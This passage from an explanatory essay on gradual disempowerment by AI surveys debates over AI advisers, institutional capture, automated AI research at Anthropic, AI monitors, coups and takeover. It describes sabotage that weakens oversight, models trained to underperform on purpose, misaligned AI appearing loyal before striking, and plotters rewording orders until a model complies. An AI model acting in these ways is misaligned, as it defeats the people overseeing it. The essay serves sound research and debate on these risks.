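He then worked out a case where alignment is not solved. B starts between three months behind A and three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. It pauses for a month to work on safety, and he assumes this work has a 50 per cent chance of success. B stays ahead only if it started more than one month ahead, which has a probability of 1/3. Its chance of winning with AI it controls is therefore 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6, a third of what it was.

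Greenblatt regards this as a failure to align AI, not as gradual disempowerment, and thinks safety mostly requires a one-time sacrifice. The defender expects people to face the same trade-off repeatedly. Even an obedient AI might tell its owners that it can build a successor that would keep them competitive but has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and ask whether they want it. Owners who fear going out of business will say yes. If they say yes ten times, with the same risk each time, the chance that all ten successors are aligned is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so they could end up with a misaligned AI even if every earlier one was honest.

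### Would people choose the cautious one?

The trade-off between safety and competitiveness affects which AI people choose as well as what they ask it to do. Duvenaud expects that in a crisis, an AI company can be confident that a misaligned model won't sabotage it only if it adopts expensive precautions, including an unacceptable amount of oversight. Meanwhile, its competitors will be about to release something similar anyway, and he expects everyone to be tempted to switch the precautions off or work around them.

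Companies will also be tempted to hand decisions to AI that is aligned, because it is faster than their managers. Once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that waits hours or weeks for its managers to think will fall behind. Greenblatt answers that managers can let a loyal AI decide everything, as long as the profits are still theirs to spend. This is a good answer if the AI is loyal, but its owners would need a way to check. Proving that an AI is trustworthy may be much more expensive than making it trustworthy, and a company that skips the proof will have an advantage over one that doesn't.

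People may also rely on advisers they know to be imperfect. Duvenaud compares them to Wikipedia, which he thinks is obviously biased on many political topics but is still the best source for most people who don't know an expert. An adviser like this could influence what millions of people consider sensible without lying. A bias shared by the most popular advisers would also be hard to correct, because people would use the same advisers to look for it.

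### Unequal advisers

Companies and states would have AI working for them, as well as individuals. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) supposes, for illustration, that people now have 60 per cent of the agency in the world and that companies and states have 20 per cent each. If each person got a personal AI and companies and states got none, people's share would grow. But it would be strange if the organisations that build and pay for the most powerful AI were the only ones not to use it.

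If everyone gets an AI to represent them, the representation will probably be unequal, because more computing power produces better thinking. Large companies can already afford better lawyers than their opponents. Kulveit thinks AI would make this difference more important, because at present both sides think with human brains. A person who sues a large company has some chance of outsmarting its best employee, but a cheap AI may have no chance of outsmarting the most expensive one.

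Even if the law gave everyone equally capable AI, a company could run many copies that share information and pursue the same plan, while the AI systems of a million citizens would work for a million people who want different things. Kulveit adds that human brains are poorly suited to running companies, which have to spread each decision over many people and lose information in the process. AI would remove that limitation, so he expects companies to gain more than individuals do.

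He acknowledges that he has little evidence. There is no good theory of what agreement two sides will reach when one reasons much better than the other. His research group tried to study this by having AI systems of different ability bargain with one another, but had to cut the work back to almost nothing because it could not find funding. In such experiments, a small disadvantage for the weaker side would support Greenblatt's view, and a large one would support Kulveit's.

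Kulveit still wants people to have loyal AI, and the 2025 paper recommends developing it. He thinks it would help somewhat, but not enough without something like a state whose purpose is to preserve its citizens' power.

Unequal AI advisers matter mainly to people who have something to negotiate with. When Greenblatt proposed AI representatives for everyone, a commenter asked what they would do for a manual worker who could no longer compete with robots. The worker has no savings and no work to withhold, and a clever representative doesn't change that. The commenter also doubted that governments and companies would let such a scheme be set up without interfering. A government might make the reasonable-sounding demand that each AI be loyal to the law first, and then rewrite the law.

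In a democracy, the worker still has a vote, and Greenblatt proposes helping people use the power they have now. A good adviser could help the worker do a lot with that vote by finding allies, explaining what a bill would do and catching false promises. But an adviser that arrives while most people still earn wages has much more to work with than one that arrives afterwards.

Duvenaud combines several of these worries in an analogy. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, and some of them have sincere human advocates. Other people, companies and governments care only about their own growth. The advocates can see what is happening, but they can't always make money as freely as people with no monkeys to look after, so they slowly become a small and weak constituency. Eventually even monkeys who own index funds have to sell their land, and then rent bankrupts them.

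Duvenaud admits that this story is complicated and invites others to point out where it fails. Davidson's reply to the earlier comparison with monkeys applies here too, since people would build the AI and could own all of it. The story depends on a large group of agents that serve nobody in the forest. These could be independent AI, or companies and states that have stopped serving people.

### An AI whose client is an institution

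Kulveit thinks AI will probably be aligned mainly to companies and governments, because they develop and use most of it. The danger is that these institutions serve people less well than they appear to. When Greenblatt said that "we" would ask AI for advice, Kulveit asked who "we" were.

He imagined a citizen who asks a helpful, honest and harmless AI about her future. It tells her that she is on course for gradual disempowerment and that avoiding it would take a massive reform of the government. But it can't advise her on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems are watching it for the government, so it offers her some mental health tips instead.

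The joke's serious point is that rules meant to prevent dangerous AI could also stop a loyal adviser from being much use. This is less convincing for legal reform, since an adviser that refuses to plan an insurrection could still help her start a party or challenge a law in court. Kulveit's worry would apply mainly where those things are illegal, or where developers are too cautious to let their systems discuss them.

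An institution may also fail to give its AI a clear purpose. Duvenaud imagines a government that deploys an AI slightly more capable than people. Some officials want its instructions to put world peace first, and others the country's own interests. The AI ends up with a muddle of both, never arranges cooperation with other countries, and keeps changing as factions compete to edit its instructions. In the end it concentrates on the growth of one power structure, and everyone else is permanently marginalised. Duvenaud suggests that the misalignment of civilisation may be "a second alignment problem".

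This could happen with an AI that follows its instructions perfectly, so it shows that obedience to a developer or government is not enough. It is weaker as a reply to Greenblatt, because the officials who lost the struggle would have had advisers too, as would voters, and someone still won it. Duvenaud conceded that he and his co-authors should perhaps have included human power grabs in their scenarios, but he thinks the line between a power grab and ordinary ambition is less clear when change is slow. Starting a company or a political party, for example, is partly an attempt to gain power.

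### Can it wait for better AI?

Some alignment researchers accept all this but see no reason to work on the problem now. They say future AI will either be aligned and clever enough to solve it, or be misaligned, in which case humanity is doomed anyway. Duvenaud himself expects that AI aligned with a person or organisation will eventually start working on the problem for them.

Davidson gives a more careful version of this argument. By the time the danger of a takeover or an AI-assisted coup is obvious, it may be too late to respond, and someone powerful will be working against any response. Gradual disempowerment gives people time to observe what is happening, understand it much better than they do today and get help from AI. They would also have a very strong reason to act if everyone were about to lose everything.

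Relying on AI that does what people want assumes that people would recognise their loss of influence while they could still reverse it. Wages can rise before they collapse, and a society may be content with a culture it no longer shapes. Davidson similarly concedes that AI advisers might fail to warn people about a future much worse than it could have been, which he finds more plausible than a failure to warn them about death. Relative disempowerment is therefore the kind most likely to go unnoticed.

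People can also see a problem clearly and still do too little about it. One commenter compared AI advisers to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports describe the dangers in detail but haven't led to enough action. Another thought the reports were less gloomy about the present course than this suggests. Either way, climate policy has been slow despite good scientific advice. People working in fossil fuels also had less influence over governments than companies would have if they provided most of the tax revenue.

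Davidson's second reason concerns AI that is only partly aligned, as in his own scenario. He thinks the distinctive danger of gradual disempowerment comes from such AI, but that further work might fix its alignment. Companies could set millions of superintelligent systems to work on the problem, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. In one year, a million of them would do more than 100 million years of one person's thinking, and gradual disempowerment would take many years.

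He expects that if the systems are aligned well enough to make some progress, their successors will be better aligned and make more. Otherwise, he thinks the work may go nowhere, perhaps because the systems are sabotaging it while pretending to help, in which case power-seeking AI is the problem after all.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users would not want 10 per cent of what AI does, and that each generation of AI multiplies this share by r when it builds the next. If r is 0.7, the share falls to 1.7 per cent after five generations. If r is 1.3, it rises to 37 per cent. It stays near 10 per cent only if r stays close to 1, which would be a coincidence unless something kept it there.

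Several things might keep it there, some of which Davidson lists. An AI might want a good score on its own task without caring whether alignment research succeeds. It wouldn't sabotage the research or hide its behaviour, but it wouldn't try very hard to find out what people really want. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this. Alignment may also become harder as AI grows more capable and does more complicated things, so that progress only keeps pace with the difficulty. Or, as in Davidson's scenario, companies may know how to make truthful AI and not bother, which research wouldn't fix.

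Automated alignment research is also easiest to trust where someone can check the result. A company can test whether a method catches models that lie about arithmetic, so it can run thousands of experiments and keep what works. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an economy will still serve people in 30 years. Rapid AI progress on problems with measurable results would therefore be little evidence of progress on problems like this one. Some readers suspected that commercial AI would develop this imbalance, since companies have more reason to train skills that customers will pay for than the ability to solve vague, slow social problems.

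Researchers can partly test AI models for sabotage. Duvenaud helped design tests of whether models could undermine their users. In one, researchers took a model trained to underperform on purpose and retrained it to do its best. It could no longer underperform effectively, which suggests that developers could get full performance from a model that would otherwise underperform. But Duvenaud notes that the test did not cover the kinds of sabotage he and his colleagues most wanted to rule out. He also thinks the most important acts of sabotage might look innocent. For example, a model might accustom users to letting it delegate work to copies of itself instead of writing programs that a trusted model could check. This would make later oversight harder.

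Kulveit objects to the case for waiting because of who will control the better AI. On the present path, he argues, the smarter an AI is, the more likely a powerful company or government created it, whereas people who expect AI to rescue them tend to imagine a superhuman intelligence that works for them personally. By the time the better AI arrives, companies and governments will have used weaker AI for years, and will already need people less and have different incentives. Individuals would have to gain a great deal of the power institutions now hold to get AI that puts them first, and nobody has explained how that would happen.

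Waiting could still be right in some cases, and Davidson's argument for it is strongest for research. A better theory of bargaining between unequal AI systems, for example, might well be easier to develop with the help of good AI, and little would be lost by leaving it until then. The argument is weakest for anything that depends on people in power still having to listen to voters and workers. This includes laws that protect people's influence, because people need influence to pass them.

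### Is it a loss to hand over decisions?

Davidson doubts the assumption behind all of this, that people should want to keep control. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. Aligned AI could be better in all these respects and handle complicated problems that people would botch, which might increase their real control over what happens to them. He thinks refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. The 2025 paper warns that governments may come to treat human decisions as an inefficiency or a security risk. Davidson thinks that view of human decisions is reasonable, and compares it to not letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

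Handing over a decision is not in itself a loss of power. A person who lets a solicitor sell her house gives up very little, because she chose the solicitor, knows roughly what a fair price is, and can cancel the instruction. One alignment researcher made a similar distinction when he argued that the right kind of AI would solve gradual disempowerment. He meant AI that acts as an extension of its user, like prosthetic legs, rather than AI that carries the user around like a sedan chair. Greenblatt agreed with him, but both kinds of AI can deliver what the user asks for, and the difference only becomes clear when the user's aims conflict with the AI's.

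The first position is hard to maintain if the AI understands far more than its user. Duvenaud encountered this problem when he tried to define what it means for an AI to mislead someone. People who make decisions with an AI's help will nearly always be mistaken about something important, even after a long discussion. A developer could require only that the AI not mislead them into the wrong decision, but then the AI judges which decision is right, and its explanations no longer give people much chance to correct it. He expects that practical uses of AI will look "pretty paternalistic for most users most of the time".

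Users' approval would not settle the matter either if AI had helped form their opinions. One commenter suggested that people could come to regard AI systems as fellow members of the moral community, and so mind less about sharing the future with them. Duvenaud asked whether he could have all the commenter's possessions on the same terms. Anyone can be made happy with an outcome by changing what they value, so he wants to know instead whether those who gain control will care about those who gave it up.

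Davidson's objection is therefore strongest while people can still take back a decision they have handed to AI. To do that, they need to be able to tell when things are going badly, have an alternative, and be able to count on someone to enforce their choice. A ten-year-old's guardian loses authority when the child grows up, and a court can remove a bad guardian before then. Delegation to AI has no set end date, and the court may have delegated its own decisions to AI as well.

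## Does the argument depend on how fast AI research is automated?

People who regret handing a decision to AI have a better chance of taking it back if they have decades to notice the mistake. How long they have depends partly on how quickly AI improves, which increasingly depends on how much of the research AI does itself. The future Kulveit and his co-authors have in mind is only partly a slow one, despite the word "gradual".

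Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will eventually compete successfully with people in almost all societal functions, but their argument doesn't rely on a sudden jump in capability. Institutions would have just as little need for people whether AI reached that point through many small improvements or a few large ones.

### What AI would have to be able to do

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes an end point where a human is never the best person for the job. Its example is a hammer company where robots shape and fit the parts faster than line workers, and AI agents run the business side. The scenario therefore assumes the automation of physical work as well as office work, and physical work is further from being automated. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, judged that general-purpose robots were about as dextrous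 as an extremely drunk person, though improving quickly.

Even when AI can do a job, people stay employed if a person working with AI does better than AI alone. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture by an OpenAI employee, describes a company whose AI systems outperform even human competitors who use AI. Human involvement then only slows the business down, so its owners have a strong commercial reason to end that involvement.

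However, people could lose their influence before AI can do every job. In Korinek and Suh's wage model, labour could stop being scarce while nearly a fifth of all tasks still required people. A ruler who wants to ignore the public mainly has to replace soldiers, police and officials, who make up a small part of the workforce. The share of jobs that AI can do is therefore a poor measure of how close people are to losing their influence, because some jobs carry much more influence than others.

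In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds an assumption that he thinks the 2025 paper should have stated, which is that AI systems will increasingly act without their owners' direct control because close control is inefficient. If this assumption is false, people might stay in charge even with very capable AI.

AI research is one of the functions that AI would have to take over. It would be strange if AI could outcompete people at running companies, writing laws and building houses but not at improving AI. The paper's argument therefore includes automated AI research, and it depends on the assumption that this automation doesn't cause an intelligence explosion or that an explosion doesn't end in takeover.

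### Four paths

| Path | What happens | What is left of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion with takeover | AI systems seize control while institutions still rely on people | Little, unless earlier handovers made the takeover easier |
| Explosion under human control | AI overtakes people at most work within a few years | Nearly all of it, on a short schedule |
| Steady progress to near-full replacement | Institutions replace people over a longer period | All of it |
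| Progress that stalls | AI does some work well and never learns to do the rest | Partial losses |

Kulveit accepts that if an intelligence explosion ends in takeover, gradual disempowerment is too slow to matter. He considers the risk from jumps in capability real and unacceptably high, and says gradual disempowerment is most relevant in worlds where a rapid loss of control doesn't happen first. The argument can still be important even if takeover is likely. For example, if takeover had a 60 per cent chance of coming first, and people slowly lost control in half of the remaining cases, gradual disempowerment would add 20 percentage points to the danger.

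If the developer keeps control of its AI systems during an intelligence explosion, everyone else still has to adjust very quickly. Companies might have to choose between slow human managers and fast AI within a year or two. Voters and judges would have little time to see how one handover to AI had worked out before the next. The immediate danger would be the concentration of power.

One advantage of a short schedule, however, is that people would still have the skills to take work back from AI. In the imagined city, the council couldn't reverse course because its accountants had retired and nobody had trained to replace them. If AI overtook human accountants in two years, most of them would still be around, and so would the caseworkers and police officers. But people would also have less time to decide, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

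If progress is steady, those skills have time to disappear without any single event that would bring crowds into the streets. This is the case Kulveit and colleagues describe. Jedlička's argument about resistance is also stronger in this case than in a rapid explosion, because people would have more elections, court cases and failed experiments to learn from.

If progress stalls, people keep their leverage wherever employers and governments still need them. Wages might even recover, as they do in Korinek and Suh's simulation of a burst of automation with a long tail of harder tasks. But losing part of that leverage could still be serious. A government with automated surveillance and policing would be harder to remove even if it still needed nurses, electricians and farmers. Those workers could still bring the country to a halt, which is a reason to expect the government would eventually have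 to bargain with them. Some countries might become long-lived dictatorships, but the loss probably wouldn't be permanent for humanity.

Mowshowitz puts most of these possibilities in a sequence. In what he calls Phase 1, people have to align AI and prevent its catastrophic misuse, and if they fail, they lose. If they succeed, they reach Phase 2, where AI is better than people at essentially everything and its lead keeps growing, yet people somehow have to stay in control. He regards gradual disempowerment as the default result of Phase 2, and so as a further danger after Phase 1 rather than a competing prediction.

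Mowshowitz is also much more pessimistic than Kulveit and colleagues about stopping gradual disempowerment. He argues that anyone who doubts that countries could agree to pause AI development should doubt even more that they could agree to limit AI use, because that would involve every company and household. He overlooks that people can limit its use in one place at a time, for instance by keeping human judges.

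Mowshowitz also warns that "gradual" is relative. Benjamin Todd, whose summary of the paper he discusses, thought the process might take five to ten years, and Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could come sooner. He quotes the researcher davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control in one to five years but human extinction only in 10 to 20, because robotics is difficult. These are individual guesses, and nobody has a model that could produce such dates reliably. If they are even roughly right, though, the third path would be nearly as fast as the second.

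### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the most detailed reason to think that steady progress might speed up. They argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in ten years even if it never speeds up its own improvement. They start with research effort, which they measure by how many human researchers, working remotely, it would take to do the same amount of thinking.

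Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. AI research effort grows much faster because the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many copies each year as the year before. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little to it. Once AI does as much research as people do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity, total research effort grows roughly as fast as AI effort.

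Doubling research effort produces less than double the progress, because the easy discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in their model and calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress in that time.

They then make several cautious assumptions about the decade after parity. Developers can't make their training runs any larger, better AI doesn't speed up AI research, efficiency improves only 2.5 times a year, and the computing power for running models only doubles. Effort still grows 2.5 × 2 = 5 times a year, and

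5^10 ≈ 10 million,

which is far more than 600. Laboratory experiments and drug trials can't all go faster because more AI systems are thinking about them, so MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. That leaves a margin of about a thousand.

The margin depends heavily on the yearly growth rate. If effort grew 2.5 times a year instead of 5, it would grow about 9,500-fold in ten years and just miss the higher requirement. The assumption about efficiency may also be generous, because researchers find better methods partly by running larger experiments, and training runs have stopped growing in this scenario. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not, and their model seems to support that, provided AI reaches parity.

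MacAskill and Moorhouse expect parity, which they define as AI being able to do almost all the thinking that research requires, within two decades, and think it fairly likely within one. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also requires AI to reach something like this point, since research is one of the functions people now perform. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about what follows parity, a slow approach to near-full replacement of people could end with a decade of very rapid change.

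Human institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening in a tenth of the time. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. At that pace, a four-year term of government would span 40 years' worth of new technology. Companies can adopt new AI in weeks, but elections, court cases and school courses would take as long as they do now, so the institutions people rely on to correct the economy are the most likely to fall behind it.

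However, AI takes over a function only when an institution adopts it. A health service can leave an excellent AI administrator unused for years because of contracts, unions or habit. MacAskill and Moorhouse model how quickly researchers could make discoveries, but not how quickly a ministry would act on them. Their argument makes a slow version of the paper's scenario less likely in the economy, where firms that delay can lose out to competitors, but it applies less to states.

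They also think that a self-reinforcing loop in AI software has a roughly even chance of making progress accelerate. This requires each doubling of research effort to at least double software performance. Otherwise, the first AI researchers might build successors that perform twice as well, those successors might achieve only a one-and-a-half-fold improvement, and the burst of progress would soon end.

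### How much AI research does AI do?

These arguments were mostly theoretical in early 2025. By late 2026, Anthropic had published measurements of how much of its own research its AI model Claude was doing. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes an index that rates different kinds of research work on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation. At level 0, people do everything. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 no person takes part.

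In August 2026, Claude was at level 4, which Anthropic describes as "leading", for 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from below 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least level 3, and none had reached level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index behind these figures from internal records such as Slack messages and calls it a prototype. Because Anthropic is rating its own work, it may be wrong about the level, but such an error is less likely to explain so large a change in six months.

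The index measures who does the work, but not how fast it goes. The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Anthropic let a small METR team examine its internal data for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the team found that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' progress in one.

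METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace rose to 1.9 times its former level, AI assistance alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

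The finding is less precise than the interval suggests. Lorica notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include models from other developers. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so progress on them may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so no one else can properly check the conclusion. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster.

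Anthropic's employees believe that AI helps them far more than the benchmark scores suggest. Those with access to its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and there is good reason to distrust it. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size and framing, and cited its own research showing that people's answers to such questions can be badly calibrated.

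Even if the employees are right, a research team may speed up much less than its members do. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which human attention had become one of the main limits on the work. AI agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question, make a decision or approve something. Agents first worked more hours than people in March 2026, and by August the agents that employees directed themselves were working six times as many hours as the employees.

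When agents wait for human answers, people slow the business down, much as in *The Silent Consensus*, and the company is similarly tempted to stop asking them. But the answers may be worth waiting for. McCandlish reported METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If a person's answer decides whether a week of computing goes to a good idea or a bad one, a company that skipped it would lose more than it gained. People would lose their place in the work only once AI made those choices about as well as they do.

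### Has the explosion begun?

Mowshowitz is among those who expect an explosion to come first, and he read the November report as evidence that it might come soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that the acceleration is several months ahead of *AI 2027* and that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. He thinks an explosion that fast would probably kill everyone before gradual disempowerment could happen. He also notes that Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Cotra works at METR but did not present this as METR's finding.

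The acceleration surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued that honest AI advisers might prevent gradual disempowerment, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thinks anyone who was had made a mistake.

A doubled pace alone doesn't show whether an explosion has begun, because that depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose AI capability, on some measure, takes a year to double. Counting that first year, ten doublings would take about four and a half years if each took 20 per cent less time than the one before, ten years if the time stayed the same, and about 26 years if each took 20 per cent longer.

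METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent faster progress over the next year, which favours the shorter schedules for now. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and one year isn't long enough to show that the acceleration will continue. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. It adds that outsiders depend almost entirely on the patchy information companies choose to release.

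The absence of level 5 work also doesn't mean that an intelligence explosion is far away. METR had objected in May that Anthropic was overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. A person who approves one good idea a day can still be part of a process that moves much faster than before. Anthropic doesn't claim that AI can design its own successor yet, but The Decoder quotes it as saying that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

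The measurements make steady progress over many decades look less likely than it did when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. They give little indication of whether an intelligence explosion would end in takeover or stay under human control, since that depends on whether the systems are aligned, not on how fast they improve. They also come from a field where AI has unusual advantages. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of published research about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and had mastered the test 15 months later. That was possible partly because it is clear whether a program has reproduced a result, whereas nobody can check a sentencing decision or a foreign policy in the same way. AI could therefore be doing most AI research while courts and ministries still relied heavily on people, which is roughly the order of events in *AI 2027*.

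### Would handovers make a takeover easier?

Kulveit and colleagues contrast their scenario with a takeover, but two of them think the slower process could help bring one about. Kulveit has said that it raises the risk of coups. Raymond Douglas says he is interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he thinks it makes takeover more likely, though he admits that the paper doesn't explain the connection well. He compares gradual disempowerment to a race between AI developers, in which each developer has a reason to take risks with safety. He thinks competition across society works in a similar but more general way.

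A society can resist a threat only if people notice it, agree on what to do and have the means to do it. Handing functions to AI may weaken all three abilities. The residents of the imagined city had lost much of each, which would have made a takeover harder to stop. A society weakened in this way could be vulnerable to a threat it would once have survived, just as people with advanced HIV often die of infections that a healthy immune system would have controlled.

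A takeover would also be easier if AI already ran the electricity grid, the payment system and the armed forces. An AI trying to take these systems from people would have to break in or persuade many people to help, while one that already ran them would only have to stop following instructions. A person who secretly controlled that AI would have the same advantage.

Coups show the mechanism most clearly because they usually depend on cooperation. Suppose a coup needs ten separate groups, such as army units, the police and the state broadcaster, and fails if any of them refuses. If each group has an 80 per cent chance of cooperating, independently of the others, the coup's chance of success is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. The table shows what happens as AI replaces the groups. The same model replaces each group, so the replaced groups either all cooperate or all refuse.

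| Who carries out the orders | Chance that the coup succeeds |
|---|---|
| People in all ten groups | 11% |
| People in five, and AI that always obeys in five | 33% |
| AI that always obeys in all ten | 100% |
| People in five, and AI that refuses nine times in ten in five | 3% |
| AI that refuses nine times in ten in all ten | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that handing work to AI doesn't have to make coups easier. AI that reliably refuses illegal orders could replace the protection human refusal gives, and a mixture of such AI and people would be safer than either alone. Kulveit's claim about coups therefore depends on what governments require of the AI they buy. Many governments would prefer AI that obeys, especially those planning to break the law.

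The comparison is a little too favourable to AI, because a plotter can rehearse with it. A general who asks a colonel whether he would support a coup seriously risks being reported. With a private copy of the model, he can reword the order ten thousand times until the model accepts it, or he can retrain the model. Human refusals aren't fully independent either, since officers watch what other officers do. But a plotter can't find out in advance how officers will respond without exposing himself, and his uncertainty helps protect everyone else.

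The case is more mixed for a takeover by AI itself. Widespread use gives people practice dealing with AI and more chances to catch a misaligned system while little is at stake. Systems from rival developers might also resist one another. An AI that was already gaining influence peacefully would have less reason to risk a fight it could lose.

Some online commenters think misaligned AI would avoid the gradual route altogether. They argue that the public already distrusts AI and would react if it saw that it was losing power, so a clever system would do better to appear loyal and then strike suddenly. But appearing loyal is compatible with gradual handovers, and might depend on them. A system that is useful for years receives more access every year without having to ask. One commenter compared AI takeover with European colonialism, which lasted for centuries but included quick, decisive campaigns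 in Mexico, Peru and India. The conquerors had better weapons and many local allies.

The importance of earlier handovers depends on how capable the attacking AI is. A superintelligent AI that could hack or persuade its way into almost anything might gain little from already running the payment system, while an AI only somewhat better than people would gain much more. Handovers therefore increase the risk most if AI spreads widely before it becomes overwhelmingly capable, and least if an intelligence explosion happens inside a data centre while the rest of the world carries on as before.

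Even then, the developer, itself an important institution, would already have handed over much of its work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic uses most. Raj reports that an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000. There were more than a billion decisions that month, so it blocked over 20,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 reach a person.

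A low number may be fine, since most of the flagged transcripts may be harmless and the staff could learn more from 50 well-chosen cases than from 5,000 random ones. But it means that people at the company now oversee AI research largely through other AI systems, which they adopted because no human team could read so much. This reliance grew through the kind of reasonable steps Kulveit and colleagues describe, inside the kind of company where a takeover would be most likely to start. If the monitors rank the wrong cases highest, the people responsible may not find out.

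## What evidence is there that human influence is already shrinking?

Anthropic's staff oversee their research agents mostly through other AI systems, but they can still switch the agents off. A company or government can delegate much of its work and lose little influence, provided it can take the work back. Kulveit and colleagues predict that people will lose the ability to change outcomes, which is worse than delegation. The best evidence for this would be cases where people object to something, try the methods that used to work, and find that those methods no longer work.

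*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes between how much effective influence people have at a given moment, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), and the probability that they lose it permanently. Almost all the evidence so far is about the current level of influence, and it covers only small parts of that influence.

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each of their three systems. In the economy, they would track how much of GDP comes from AI, counted separately from labour and capital, how far people still oversee major company decisions, and how much money AI spends unsupervised. In culture, they would track how much popular content AI creates, how many people have close relationships with AI, and how persuasive AI is. For the state, they would track the complexity of new laws, AI's role in courts, policymaking and security services, and whether elections still affect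 what governments do.

Few of these indicators measure human influence directly. Most measure how widely people use AI, which would almost certainly rise if AI was useful, even if people stayed firmly in charge. An increase in use is therefore very weak evidence that human influence is shrinking.

### Counting who can get their way

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, propose a more direct measure in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a matter whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a mathematical paper on combining a group's beliefs, uses the same idea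 to define a dictator as a decisive coalition of one.

Moon and Boudreaux track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also describe how AI can reduce human influence by replacing people in decisions, joining the group that decides, or choosing which options people see.

A council of five shows how the measures work. With n members and simple majority voting, a minimal coalition has q members, where q is the smallest whole number greater than n/2. If h of the members are human, the number of minimal coalitions made up only of people is

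C(h, q) = h! / (q! (h − q)!),

or zero if h is smaller than q. For five members, q is 3. The table shows what happens as AI takes over seats one at a time.

| Seats held by AI | All-human majorities of three | People who must agree to win without AI | People the AI needs, if its seats vote together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 of 5 | Not applicable |
| 1 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
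| 3 | 0 | They cannot win | 0 |

Replacing two of the five members with AI systems removes nine of the ten possible all-human majorities of three, so human influence can fall much faster than the number of human members. Once AI systems hold three seats, they can pass anything by themselves if they vote together. This matches what Moon and Boudreaux call the terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition can decide every choice.

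That description also fits a jury that must be unanimous. The jury's only decisive coalition is all twelve jurors, and nobody would call them disempowered. An auditor therefore has to look at the size and membership of the coalitions as well as their number. Size matters even when everyone involved is human. If the council shrank to three people because software did the other members' work, two people could settle everything, and an auditor who checked only for AI members would miss the change.

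AI can reduce human influence without holding a formal seat. A councillor who always votes as her AI assistant advises has in practice given it her vote. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI has authority over. The trend in each measure matters more than its level at any one time.

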